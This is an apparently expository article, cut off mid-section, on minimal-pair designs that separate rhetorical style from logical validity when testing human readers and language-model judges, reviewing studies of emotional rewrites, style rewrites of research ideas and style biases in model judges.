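# Minimal-pair designs for separating rhetorical style from soundness in argument-judging experiments

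## What matched argument pairs are for

An argument can persuade through good reasoning or good wording, and matched argument pairs are a way to tell which. A researcher writes two versions of an argument that are meant to differ in only one respect, shows them to a judge, and checks whether the verdict changes. The judge can be a person or a language model, and the verdict can be a rating, an acceptance or rejection, or a choice of the better of two arguments.

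Researchers need matched pairs because eloquence and sound reasoning often occur together in ordinary texts. Suppose a collection holds 100 pairs of arguments, and in 80 of them the better-reasoned argument is also the more eloquent one. A judge that considers only eloquence and a judge that considers only reasoning will make the same choices in those 80 pairs, so knowing that a judge tends to prefer eloquent arguments isn't enough to tell which kind it is. The other 20 pairs would separate the two judges in principle, but the arguments in them probably also differ in topic, length and evidence, and any of these could explain the choice.

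Statisticians call this confounding. A confounder is a third variable, such as the writer's skill, that influences both the factor under study (the wording) and the outcome (the verdict). In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) criticize earlier work on emotional appeals for comparing existing arguments without controlling for their other differences.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) ranks 22 debaters, some human and some language models, on 192 debates. The nine language-model set-ups took the top nine places in the ranking by crowd workers' preferences, which drew on 9,702 comparisons. The order changed substantially in the ranking by an automated logic score, where the humans were much more competitive. The paper interprets this as the language models winning over the crowd with rhetorical polish that their logic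 did not match. That may well be right, but the debates cannot show that wording caused the gap, because the debaters did not deliver matched speeches and the automated judge that scored logic might also respond to wording.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) instructs its model judge to ignore length and writing style. This is a sensible instruction, but only an experiment can show whether the judge follows it.

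### The terms

An argument here means an attempt to support a point of view with reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* divides it into premises (the reasons), a conclusion (the point of view) and an inference (the step from the premises to the conclusion).

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The premises themselves can be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* illustrates this with an argument like "All toasters are gold, all gold things are time machines, so all toasters are time machines." An argument can also be invalid even though its premises and conclusion are all true, as in "All popes live in the Vatican, John Paul II lived in the Vatican, so John Paul II was a pope." The conclusion doesn't follow, because people who aren't popes can live there too. A sound argument is valid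 and has true premises.

Few everyday arguments are valid in this strict sense. A forecast of heavy rain is a good reason to take an umbrella, but it does not guarantee that the umbrella will be useful. For such arguments, informal logicians use a looser counterpart of soundness, called cogency here. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient to support it. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) separates cogency from effectiveness, an argument's power to persuade an audience through qualities such as emotional appeal and clarity.

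Rhetorical style is the wording of an argument, including its tone, imagery, formality and loaded words, as distinct from what it claims and how the claims connect. Before evaluating an argument, informal logicians "standardize" it by cutting digressions and repetition, turning rhetorical questions into plain statements, and listing the premises and conclusion that remain. This provides a rough test, in which two versions differ only in style if they standardize to the same list. Style and content cannot always be separated cleanly, because writers sometimes use a metaphor to support a conclusion and not just to decorate it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

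Experimenters usually vary an argument's validity and hold the truth of its premises fixed, even though people often ask whether judges reward soundness or merely good phrasing. One reason is that a false premise tests knowledge as well as reasoning. A judge who knows nothing about bridges may accept a false claim about load tests and still reason well from it. Another reason is that beliefs about an argument's content strongly influence how judges assess its logic. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* describes a classic experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues, in which people wrongly called invalid arguments valid about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. An edit that makes a premise false will often make the argument less believable too, so the experimenter could not tell which change affected the verdict.

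Validity is easier to handle than soundness because, on the standard view, it depends only on an argument's form. The experimenter can break the inference without changing the facts, and can establish the right answer by logic. Little is lost by testing validity instead, because if the premises are true in both versions, the valid version is sound and the invalid one is not.

### One argument in four versions

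The table gives one short argument in every combination of two styles and two kinds of logic.

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | If a bridge passes the load test, it is safe. This bridge passed. So it is safe. | If a bridge is safe, it passes the load test. This bridge passed. So it is safe. |
| **Ornate** | If a bridge comes through the stern ordeal of the load test, it is safe for every soul who crosses. This noble span came through. Safe it is, then, for every soul who crosses. | If a bridge is safe for every soul who crosses, it comes through the stern ordeal of the load test. This noble span came through. Safe it is, then, for every soul who crosses. |

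The invalid versions reverse the first sentence, so that every safe bridge passes the test, but some unsafe bridges may pass too, perhaps because the test is too light. Concluding that a bridge is safe because it passed is then a mistake that logicians call affirming the consequent. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, report that people accepted arguments of this form roughly 60–70% of the time in earlier experiments with abstract content. Their everyday example is that all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. The flaw becomes obvious when "roses" is replaced with "humans".

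The two plain versions contain exactly the same words in a different order, and so do the two ornate ones. A judge therefore cannot find the invalid version by its length or vocabulary. (The reversed sentence is also a different factual claim, and perhaps a more believable one, so the edit is not perfectly clean.)

The ornate versions add imagery and praise, but not phrases like "beyond all doubt". In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) count an unsupported intensifier as a change in the claim, because it commits the writer to the claim more strongly.

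Within each column of the table, the logic is the same and the style differs. If a judge rates the ornate valid version above the plain valid one, the logic cannot be the reason. Within each row, the style is the same and the logic differs, so a judge that accepts the plain valid version and rejects the plain invalid one has responded to something other than style. Averaged over many arguments, the differences within columns give the style effect, and the differences within rows give the validity effect.

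The diagonal comparisons, which change style and validity together, are less useful. Pairing an ornate valid argument with a plain invalid one recreates the original problem, because a judge that favors ornate style and a judge that follows logic will both choose the first. When a plain valid argument is paired with an ornate invalid one, a judge that picks the ornate version has let style outweigh logic, but a judge that picks the plain one may have followed the logic or may just prefer plain style.

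### Why one kind of pair is not enough

Much of the research on model judges uses only edits that should not change the verdict. The experimenter changes the length, formatting or tone of a text, and the judge passes if its verdict stays the same. A judge that accepts every argument also passes. Chen and colleagues compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. The judge's style effect is zero because it accepts both the plain and the ornate bridge arguments, but it also accepts both invalid versions.

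Pairs that change only the logic, by contrast, can't show whether style affects a judge's verdict. A judge that reasons correctly about plain text but accepts anything ornate would look perfect if tested only on the two plain versions. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit would also look highly sensitive to logic, although it is only unstable.

Chen and colleagues turn this into two scores. S is the probability that a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that should not matter, and R is the probability that it changes its verdict after an edit that should. The judge with one fixed verdict gets S = 1 and R = 0, and the judge that always flips gets S = 0 and R = 1. Both average 0.5, so the average does not distinguish these two useless judges. The paper also proves that any combination of S and R is possible, so a high score on one guarantees nothing about the other.

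The gap is large in practice. Chen and colleagues tested seven model judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, and human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. At settings where S was at least 0.90, the judges averaged an S of 0.945 but an R of only 0.319, so they missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. Overreaching claims differ from invalid inferences, so the figure does not carry over directly to arguments like the one about the bridge, but it does show that steadiness under rewording is weak evidence of good judgment.

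*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) closes part of the loophole by changing the scoring. A model judge counts as robust to style only if it picks the correct answer in both the plain and the polished version, so a consistently wrong judge earns no credit.

### Where the idea comes from

The term "minimal pair" comes from the study of speech sounds. "Let" and "lit" differ in one vowel and mean different things, which shows that English treats the two vowels as separate sounds. Language model researchers later applied the idea to grammar. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Because probability also depends on a sentence's length and on how common its words are, the two sentences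 have essentially the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Some generated sentences are odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both sentences in the pair are equally odd, so the oddness cannot explain a difference between them. Similarly, both arguments in a matched pair share a topic, so a judge's boredom with that topic has little effect on the comparison.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, report that minimal pairs for grammar now exist in more than a hundred languages, but they consider the labels the method's weak point. About 20 people judged each of 348 BLiMP pairs, and for 19 of the pairs, no more than half chose the sentence labeled as good. Labels are easier to establish for short formal arguments, where logic determines them, than for everyday arguments, which are judged on cogency.

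Two proposals from 2020 brought the approach closer to argument judging. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) addresses a problem much like that of the eloquent essays. In one well-known data set, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in the examples where it does. A model can exploit such gaps to score well without understanding much. The researchers therefore had experts make small changes to test items, typically changing the correct answer. Models performed worse on these contrast sets, in some cases by as much as 25%.

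In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) drew on software testing to name two kinds of matched-pair test. An invariance test changes something irrelevant and checks that the output stays the same. A directional expectation test changes something relevant and checks that the output moves in a known direction, or at least not in the wrong one. They tried both on a commercial program that rates how positive a text is. Swapping place names changed its output in 20.8% of cases, and adding insults such as "You are lame" to messages made the rating more positive in 34.6%.

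A style rewrite of an argument is an invariance test, and a validity edit is a small contrast set. "Minimal" means something different for arguments than it does for grammar. The two versions of an argument must differ in few properties, and the number of altered words is a poor guide to that. An ornate rewrite may replace nearly every word and leave the argument intact, while swapping "some" for "all" can make it invalid.

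### Who uses these designs

Long before model judges existed, psychologists crossed validity with other properties, usually the believability of the conclusion. A typical set from *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* has eight arguments, two for each combination of validity and believability. The arguments are not matched, though, since one valid example concerns dogs and felines while its invalid counterpart concerns writers and actresses. Researchers now give language models the same kind of test. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a shared challenge for research teams that used 960 arguments in four balanced groups.

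The closest parallel to the bridge example in research with people comes from studies of explanations. Weisberg and colleagues wrote good and bad explanations of psychological findings and added irrelevant neuroscience to half of them, a design that *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* revisits. *Idea Technology and Ideology* summarizes a follow-up in which the neuroscience raised ratings, especially for the bad explanations. However, the added sentences changed more than style, because they made claims of their own, and experts thought they made the good explanations worse.

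Argumentation researchers adopted the method more recently. Chen and Eger had a language model rewrite real arguments, many of them from parliamentary debates, to raise or lower their emotional intensity while keeping the meaning. Readers compared each version with a different argument for the same side, rather than with its own rewrite, because Chen and Eger worried that a direct comparison would mostly reveal readers' opinions about whether emotion belongs in an argument. The verdict stayed the same in over half of the cases, and when it changed, emotion helped more often than it hurt.

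Matched pairs have a practical use in testing model judges. Developers use these judges to evaluate other models at a scale human raters cannot reach, and a judge that rewards polish will favor polished models. Li and colleagues argue that existing test collections are of limited help in finding such judges. Many collections pair answers from two different models, so differences in style already influenced which answer people labeled as better. Rewriting the answers afterwards adds another style difference and can invalidate the label, since people judged the original texts. Li and colleagues therefore built their own pairs by first planting a known error in one of two answers and then producing polished and padded versions.

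## Rewriting the style while the reasoning stays fixed

A style rewrite should change how an argument sounds without changing its premises, conclusion or inference. But a writer who makes an argument warmer or grander can easily add a reason or make a claim more precise. A judge that prefers the new version may then be responding to the stronger argument rather than to its style.

### The procedure

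The experimenter first lists the argument's premises, its conclusion, and how they connect, all of which must stay the same. The bridge argument has two premises (any bridge that passes the load test is safe, and this bridge passed) and one conclusion (this bridge is safe). They connect because the first premise covers every bridge that passes, and the second identifies this bridge as one of them.

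The next step is to choose a single style property to change, such as warmth, formality or imagery.

The experimenter then rewrites the argument, by hand or with a rewriting model. A warm version might read, "Our dear old bridge has carried us for ninety years, and it sailed through the load test. Of course it is safe." Finally, the experimenter lists the new version's premises, conclusion and the connection between them, preferably without looking at the old list, and compares the two lists.

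This rewrite fails because it changes the reasoning as well as the style. It drops the premise that links the test to safety and adds ninety years of service as a reason to trust the bridge. "Sailed through" also changes the claim from passing to passing easily. A cleaner warm version is "If a bridge passes the load test, it is safe. Our beloved bridge passed. So our beloved bridge is safe." The word "beloved" adds a claim too, but it has no bearing on whether the bridge will hold.

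Published rewrites have the same problem. Chen and Eger used GPT-4o for their emotional rewriting. Their instructions asked for the same stance on the same topic, in a similar style and length, but not for the same premises. One German argument in their data says that sharks can get cancer and mentions that scientists have already found it in them. GPT-4o's emotional version laments the fate of the "kings of the oceans" and leaves out that finding. The paper presents this as a case in which emotion made an argument less convincing, but the loss of its best evidence would explain the result equally well.

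The paper's other full example, a speech about help for Ukraine, illustrates emotion making an argument more convincing. Its calm version changes "millions in donations" to "financial contributions". In both examples, the version supposed to be less convincing also lost evidence. Comparing the lists would have caught both changes.

### Adding a sentence or changing words

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, asked eight language models to make fallacious arguments more emotional while keeping the argument itself, either by adding one sentence or by changing only the word choices. Two students then judged a sample of 200 rewrites.

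| Technique | Edit | Average words added | Reasoning kept | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery (a mental picture) | New sentence | 19.8 | 99% | 77% |
| Storytelling (an anecdote) | New sentence | 24.5 | 94% | 87% |
| Loaded words (strong connotations) | Substitution | 4.5 | 87% | 95% |
| Vivid language (sensory, descriptive or charged words) | Substitution | 8.6 | 74% | 96% |

Adding a sentence leaves the original words in place, so the original reasoning usually survives, but the new sentence can introduce a new premise. One argument in the study is that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. The imagery version adds an invitation to imagine "watching them playfully dart around the room", which is a separate reason to want a ferret. Another argument is that paranormal activity is real because the speaker has experienced it. In the storytelling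 version, the speaker and some friends also visit a haunted hotel and capture "some compelling evidence".

The students' guidelines told them to reject rewrites that altered or omitted key parts of the original, and neither of these rewrites does that. The 99% for imagery therefore shows that the rewrites omitted very little, but it's weaker evidence that they added nothing new. Added sentences also make the argument longer, which a judge may notice, and they often fit awkwardly.

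Substituting words keeps the length nearly constant and makes the text read more smoothly, but any swap can alter a claim. In one rewrite, "People who don't like K-pop are racist" became "People who hate K-pop are racist", which accuses fewer people. In another, a church "involved" in a cover-up became "complicit" in it, which implies that the church acted knowingly.

How often this happens depends on the rewriting model. A few models lower the 87% average for loaded words, and one of them scored 40%. Vivid language caused trouble for seven of the eight models, so Chen and colleagues dropped it from their main experiment, even though it produced the most coherent texts.

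### Hedges and intensifiers

Words like "may", "probably" and "in most cases" limit what the writer claims, but they can look like matters of tone, and an editor who wants a more confident style will cut them first. Suppose that nine out of ten bridges that pass a certain test are safe. "This bridge passed, so it is probably safe" is then a reasonable argument. Deleting "probably" makes it a bad one, because the premises no longer support the whole conclusion.

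The effect of removing a hedge also depends on where it was. If it was in the conclusion, the premises must now support a stronger claim. If it was in a premise, the conclusion gets more support, but the premise may now be false. Adding an intensifier such as "certainly" or "always" has similar effects.

A style rewrite should keep every word that sets how strong, certain or general a claim is, including "some", "often" and "at least" as well as the obvious hedges. Some emphatic words also belong in this group. "Extremely unhealthy" is a stronger medical claim than "unhealthy", but "tragically" in "tragically unhealthy" mostly expresses regret, so a rewrite can change it. An experimenter can also test whether judges notice a missing hedge, but should count that edit as a change in the claim, not the style.

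*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats certainty as part of style. It rewrites research ideas in several styles, including "Overconfident", which expresses the claims with greater certainty. Human annotators judged that 37 of 40 such rewrites preserved the idea's scientific substance. But the paper's description of substance lists the research question, mechanism, variables, constraints, methodology and contribution, and doesn't mention the strength of the claims. Changing "This method may reduce errors" to "This method will reduce errors" would preserve all six but strengthen the claim, so a judge that scores the two versions differently isn't necessarily mistaken.

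### Emotion in real arguments

Chen and Eger ran their experiment on 250 test cases, 150 in English and 100 in German. Most came from parliamentary debates, and the rest from an English debating website and a German collection of arguments about factual statements. Each case started with two different arguments for the same side, one chosen as emotional and one as unemotional. GPT-4o wrote a calmer version of the first and a more emotional version of the second.

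Readers then compared four pairs of arguments: the two originals, each original with the other argument's rewrite, and the two rewrites. For each pair, they said which argument was more convincing or that the two were equal. The pair of originals was the baseline. If a reader preferred the emotional argument in that pair but no longer preferred it after GPT-4o had made it less emotional, the emotion had made it more convincing to that reader.

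To check the content, three crowdworkers rated each of 50 sampled rewrites against its original. The average similarity was 4.5 on a five-point scale, where 5 means identical content in a different tone and 4 means the same claims with minor differences in content. This is a good score, but it could mean that half the ratings were 4s, and even one lost detail can matter, as it did in the shark argument.

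Readers' verdicts stayed the same in about 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the collection. In the three parliamentary collections, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by 8 percentage points on average. On the debating website, emotion helped about as often as it hurt. In the German arguments about facts, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that readers want evidence on such topics, which seems plausible.

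One reason to be careful with these figures is that some of the edits were weak. When GPT-4o toned down the emotional arguments in the German factual collection, their emotion score, based on readers' comparisons, fell only from −0.38 to −0.46. The same edit lowered the score of the German parliamentary speeches from 0.32 to −0.38. If readers barely noticed a change in emotion, an unchanged verdict is weak evidence about emotion's effect.

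The other reason is that readers never judged the same pair twice, so nobody knows how often they would have changed their minds without any edit. Many of the choices were probably close, since all five readers agreed on the more convincing argument in only about 10% of comparisons. Random changes wouldn't necessarily cancel out, because all three edited pairs make the first argument less emotional relative to the second. Any change by a reader who initially preferred the first argument therefore counts as evidence that emotion helped, and any change by a reader who initially preferred the second counts as evidence that it hurt. If readers prefer the emotional originals more often than the unemotional ones, chance alone will make emotion look helpful.

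Chen and Eger gave the same comparisons to 11 language models, from very small ones to GPT-4o. The models kept the same verdict in roughly 48% to 68% of cases, and emotion helped more often than it hurt for all but one model. That resembles the human pattern, but the models often changed their verdicts on different arguments than people did. Chen and Eger also scored how well each model predicted whether emotion would help, hurt or make no difference in each case. The best scores were 0.42 in English and 0.45 in German, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.33. Two judges can therefore have similar average style effects and still disagree about most individual arguments.

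### Emotion in bad arguments

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues asked whether emotional wording makes mistakes in reasoning harder to spot. They took 200 short fallacious arguments from educational websites, 40 for each of five fallacies, such as attacking the speaker or generalizing from one case. Four language models produced 800 rewrites using imagery, storytelling and loaded words. Three readers judged each of the 1,000 arguments. They named the fallacy or chose "none", rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5, and reported the emotion they felt most strongly.

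The researchers chose these four models mainly because they had preserved the reasoning well. In the sample the students checked, the four kept it intact in every imagery and loaded-words rewrite, and in nearly every storytelling one. But the sample had only 25 rewrites per model, spread over four techniques, so each perfect score is based on about six arguments. A model that fails to preserve the reasoning in one rewrite in five would still get six out of six about a quarter of the time.

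Readers called about 91% of the originals fallacious, and about 86% of the rewrites. They were also worse at naming the fallacy in the rewrites. The study measures this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many cases of each fallacy readers found with how often they were right when they named it. F1 was 0.563 for the originals and about 14.5% lower, in relative terms, for the rewrites. It fell least with imagery, to an average of 0.505, and further with loaded words (0.473) and storytelling (0.468).

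Extra length doesn't seem to be the cause, because readers did better on the rewrites that added more words. Chen and colleagues suggest that substituted words make the fault harder to see because they are mixed into the faulty argument, whereas an added sentence leaves the argument intact.

The rewrites scored only 0.04 standard deviations above the originals on convincingness, a negligible difference. The arguments were poor to begin with, and 59% of all ratings were the lowest possible. Emotional wording apparently made readers worse at saying what was wrong with an argument without making them much more likely to believe it.

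The study also reports that readers who felt fear or sadness identified fallacies less well than readers who felt enjoyment (F1 of 0.283 and 0.337, against 0.528). This is weaker evidence than the comparison between originals and rewrites, because the researchers controlled which version readers saw but not what they felt. Readers often felt nothing, or a different emotion from the intended one. The arguments that frightened people may also have contained fallacies that were harder to identify.

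#### Why sound arguments are needed too

Every argument in this experiment was fallacious, so the drop from 91% to 86% has two possible explanations. Emotional wording may have made readers worse at telling good arguments from bad ones (a fall in discriminability, in signal detection terms), or it may have made them more willing to accept any argument (a shift in criterion).

Suppose the researchers had included sound arguments, and readers had wrongly called 20% of the plainly worded ones fallacious. If that figure stayed at 20% for the emotional versions, readers would be missing more bad arguments without doing any better on the good ones, so they would be worse at telling the two apart. If it fell to about 13%, they would be accepting more of both kinds, and their ability to tell them apart would be roughly unchanged. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases because it included no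 sound arguments and so could not measure this error rate.

Some of the fall in F1 probably reflects real confusion about which fallacy is which. A reader who calls a circular argument an attack on the speaker has not accepted it, so readiness to accept arguments can't explain this kind of mistake. But sorting bad arguments into types is a different skill from separating them from good ones, so the fall is only limited evidence about the second skill. Chen and colleagues list the lack of fallacy-free arguments as a limitation, though they discuss it as a problem for comparing convincingness.

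### Research ideas in several styles

AI systems can now produce research ideas far faster than anyone can test them, so other models often choose which ones to pursue. Ji and colleagues applied style rewrites to this problem. They took 600 ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences and had the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each one in several ways. Some rewrites changed the style, making the text longer, grander or more confident, or putting more stress on novelty or practical uses. Others changed the substance by hollowing the idea out, adding a flaw or enriching it. Six model judges scored the versions on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity.

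Two annotators checked 320 of the style rewrites against their sources and found that 93.1% preserved the scientific substance and 90.9% were of equal quality. A breakdown by style covers 240 pairs, of which 92.5% preserved the substance, and apparently leaves out the novelty and practical-use versions. Simple paraphrases preserved the substance in 97.5% of cases, but versions that combined a grand vision, novelty claims and practical uses did so in only 87.5%. Heavier restyling changed the idea more often, which is a problem because one would also expect it to produce the largest style effects.

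The study's style index is the average score gap between a styled version and a plain paraphrase of the same idea. The paraphrase is a good baseline because DeepSeek-V3 wrote both versions, so a judge's general preference for model-written prose cannot explain the gap. The index averaged 0.566 points across the four general-purpose judges.

But the index ignores the direction of the gap. A judge that rewards grand language and one that punishes it can get the same score, and so can a judge whose scores fluctuate at random. The largest gap, 1.185 points, was for clarity. Clarity is partly a property of the writing, so a judge that gives a wordy version a lower clarity score may be scoring correctly.

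The paper's title suggests that style beats substance, but the evidence is mixed. When a strong idea in plain language was paired with a weak idea in persuasive language, the four judges scored the strong idea higher only 55.4% of the time. They also did badly on a more general test of substance, which included pairs such as an enriched idea and the plain one. On that test they scored the better idea higher only 50.4% of the time, with ties counted as failures. The two tests use different pairs, so the comparison is rough, but persuasive language does not seem to have made the judges any worse, and they may just be poor at recognizing good ideas.

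One of the specialized judges was steady only because it gave nearly everything the same score. When it was given a fixed set of background literature, it had a style index of 0.078 and never scored the better idea higher.

Style still affected which ideas would be selected. The researchers ranked all 600 ideas in their plain versions and again in each style. On average, 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30 changed. An equal bonus for every idea would not have changed the ranking, so either the restyling helped some ideas more than others or the scores were noisy. Asking the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring made little difference; the style index was 0.581.

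### Judges from 2024 and 2026

Many well-known findings about the biases of model judges come from models that are now out of date. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated tests from CALM, an earlier collection of such biases. They focused on models that return probabilities instead of text, but also tested seven ordinary language models, two from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

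In each test, a judge chose between a better and a worse answer to a question, before and after an edit to one of them. The edits gave an answer an emotional tone, added an invented citation, or padded it with redundant phrases. The original tests padded only the worse answer, and seem to have added citations only to the worse answer too. Lukassen and colleagues applied every edit to both answers, one at a time.

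They also sent every unedited prompt twice, which gives the baseline that the experiment on parliamentary speeches lacked. If a judge changes 12% of its verdicts after an edit and 4% when the prompt is simply repeated, its excess is 8 percentage points. For emotional tone, the excess was 17 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30 for GPT-4o, and between 29 and 38 for the 2026 judges, so judges are still sensitive to tone.

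The table gives the percentage of verdicts that favored the better answer, before and after each edit.

| Edit | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Median 2026 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone on better answer | 87 → 71 | 99 → 38 | 97 → 30 |
| Emotional tone on worse answer | 87 → 82 | 99 → 99 | 97 → 99 |
| Invented citation on better answer | 59 → 65 | 62 → 48 | 67 → 31 |
| Invented citation on worse answer | 59 → 47 | 62 → 75 | 67 → 89 |
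| Padding on better answer | 86 → 95 | 99 → 95 | 97 → 85 |
| Padding on worse answer | 86 → 72 | 99 → 97 | 97 → 98 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded citations and padding, as expected from the older literature. The 2026 judges penalized both, and they penalized padding despite instructions not to let length influence them.

Because the effect changes direction, it matters which answer is edited. Someone who padded only the worse answers would conclude that the 2026 judges are almost immune to padding, since their accuracy goes from 97% to 98%. If they added citations only to the worse answers, the judges would seem to improve, from 67% to 89%. They would have to edit the better answers to see that the judges are reacting to the padding and citations themselves. A style rewrite that could help or hurt an answer should therefore be tested on both the better and the worse answers.

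These reactions may not all be mistakes. The citations were fake, and some were absurd. One answer about the life of a bird included an invented quotation from Nelson Mandela about leaving the nest. Distrusting an answer like that is reasonable, and a fair test of deference to authority would need real citations.

The emotion test has a deeper problem because its "better" and "worse" answers were meant to differ largely in presentation. The questions came from mathematics and science, and the model that wrote the answers had instructions to make both correct and complete, but the worse one less clear and coherent. One angry rewrite of a good answer begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" A judge that then prefers a calm but clumsier answer is weighing one fault of presentation against another. The substance is the same in both, so the choice doesn't show style overriding substance.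 The kind of emotion also mattered. The median 2026 judge kept its verdict 56% of the time when the better answer became cheerful, compared with 20% to 25% when it became angry, sad or fearful.

Some emotional rewrites changed the verdict of almost every judge, and others changed almost none. Differences between the prompts accounted for about 90% of the variation in whether the 2026 judges changed their verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues point out that these items may be hard for any model, or that the rewrites may have changed more than the tone. They did not have people check the rewrites, so they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

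## Breaking the reasoning while the style stays fixed

A validity edit should break or repair the step from premises to conclusion while keeping the argument's tone, length and vocabulary the same. In short formal arguments, swapping two phrases is often enough. However, an edit that breaks the logic has to alter, move or remove a claim, so judges may respond to the change in claims as well as to the change in logic.

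### The available edits

The table starts from the valid bridge argument: "If a bridge passes the load test, it is safe. This bridge passed. So it is safe."

| Edit | Broken version | What stays fixed | What else moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the conditional | If a bridge is safe, it passes the load test. This bridge passed. So it is safe. | Words, length, conclusion | The first premise becomes a different claim |
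| Exchange the second premise and the conclusion | If a bridge passes the load test, it is safe. This bridge is safe. So it passed. | Words, length, first premise | The conclusion |
| Change the quantifier ("all" to "some") | Some bridges that pass the load test are safe. This bridge passed. So it is safe. | Length, conclusion, every word but one | The first premise becomes weaker and easier to believe |
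| Remove the linking premise | This bridge passed the load test. So it is safe. | Conclusion | Length; readers may supply the missing premise |

The first two edits only rearrange the words. The reversal keeps the conclusion but changes the rule. The exchange does the opposite, and a judge may find test records less interesting than safety.

Changing the quantifier alters only one word, but if "some" appears only in broken versions, a judge can score perfectly by rejecting every argument that contains it. The set therefore needs valid arguments with "some" as well, such as "Some bridges are old. All old things need inspecting. So some bridges need inspecting." Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, count 64 possible pairs of premises in traditional syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments built from "all", "some"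 and "no". Of these, 27 support a valid conclusion, so there are plenty to choose from.

Removing the linking premise is the crudest of the four. It cuts the argument from 17 words to 10, and most readers will fill the gap without noticing, because people rarely spell out such rules. A judge that accepts the result may have reasoned correctly from a premise it supplied itself. A neater way to break the link is to replace one of its terms. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes a pair in which "All B are C" becomes "All Q are C", so nothing connects A to C. In the bridge argument, the rule could concern a paint test while the bridge still passes a load test.

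### When the broken version is easier to believe

The reversed bridge argument is flawed test material because reversing the conditional makes the argument invalid but also makes its premise more plausible, and these changes push the judge in opposite directions. Hardly anyone would deny that a safe bridge passes its load test, but an engineer could object to the original premise, that passing guarantees safety, because a load test reveals little about rust or floods.

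If a judge accepts valid arguments 30 percentage points more often than invalid ones, other things being equal, and accepts arguments with the more believable rule 12 points more often, the measured validity effect in the bridge pair will be only 18 points. If the edit had made the rule harder to believe, the measured effect would have been 42 points.

One remedy is to use both rules and both conclusions, so that the differences cancel out:

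| First premise | Second premise | Conclusion | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a bridge passes, it is safe | This bridge passed | It is safe | Valid |
| If a bridge is safe, it passes | This bridge passed | It is safe | Invalid |
| If a bridge is safe, it passes | This bridge is safe | It passed | Valid |
| If a bridge passes, it is safe | This bridge is safe | It passed | Invalid |

Every premise and every conclusion now occurs once in a valid argument and once in an invalid one. Comparing the first two rows gives 18 points, comparing the last two gives 42, and the average is the correct 30. Averaging works if believability adds the same amount to valid and invalid arguments. It may not, so the two comparisons are worth reporting separately.

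Researchers more often balance only the believability of conclusions. Bertolazzi and colleagues built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. For each set, they wrote all 64 types of syllogism once with a true conclusion ("Some dogs are canines") and once with a false one ("Some dogs are cats"). This controls for belief in the conclusion, but it would not fix the problem with the bridge pair, whose two versions have the same conclusion but differ in a premise.

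Using invented words removes prior beliefs about an argument's content. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, replaced the words "calculators", "machines" and "computers" with "blargs", "zimons" and "glorps". But nonsense words may still bias judgments. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that both people and models leaned slightly towards calling nonsense arguments valid. Nonsense words also make an argument's style harder to change, since a writer can hardly make a passage about blargs moving or grand without giving the word some meaning.

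Stipulated premises keep the ordinary words but require the judge to suspend belief. In one task from Lampinen and colleagues, the judge had to suppose that puddles are bigger than seas and say what follows. People and models both did well, and the content had no detectable effect on their accuracy. However, the inference was very easy, so the stipulation may not explain these results.

Finally, the experimenter can show each premise and conclusion on its own, ask how believable it is, and use the ratings to adjust for any remaining differences in the analysis. Bertolazzi and colleagues had their models classify 1,056 conclusions, each shown alone, as true or false. This is better than relying on the experimenter's sense of what is plausible, because the judge's beliefs are what matter.

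### Two large formal sets

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, generated 10,752 arguments by combining two vocabularies (ordinary English and pronounceable nonwords), 48 contents, 14 families of sentence templates and eight argument forms. They kept 10,720 after removing some whose nouns and verbs shared a stem. The templates express the same kind of rule in different ways, for example as a conditional, as a statement about all trains, or as one set lying inside another.

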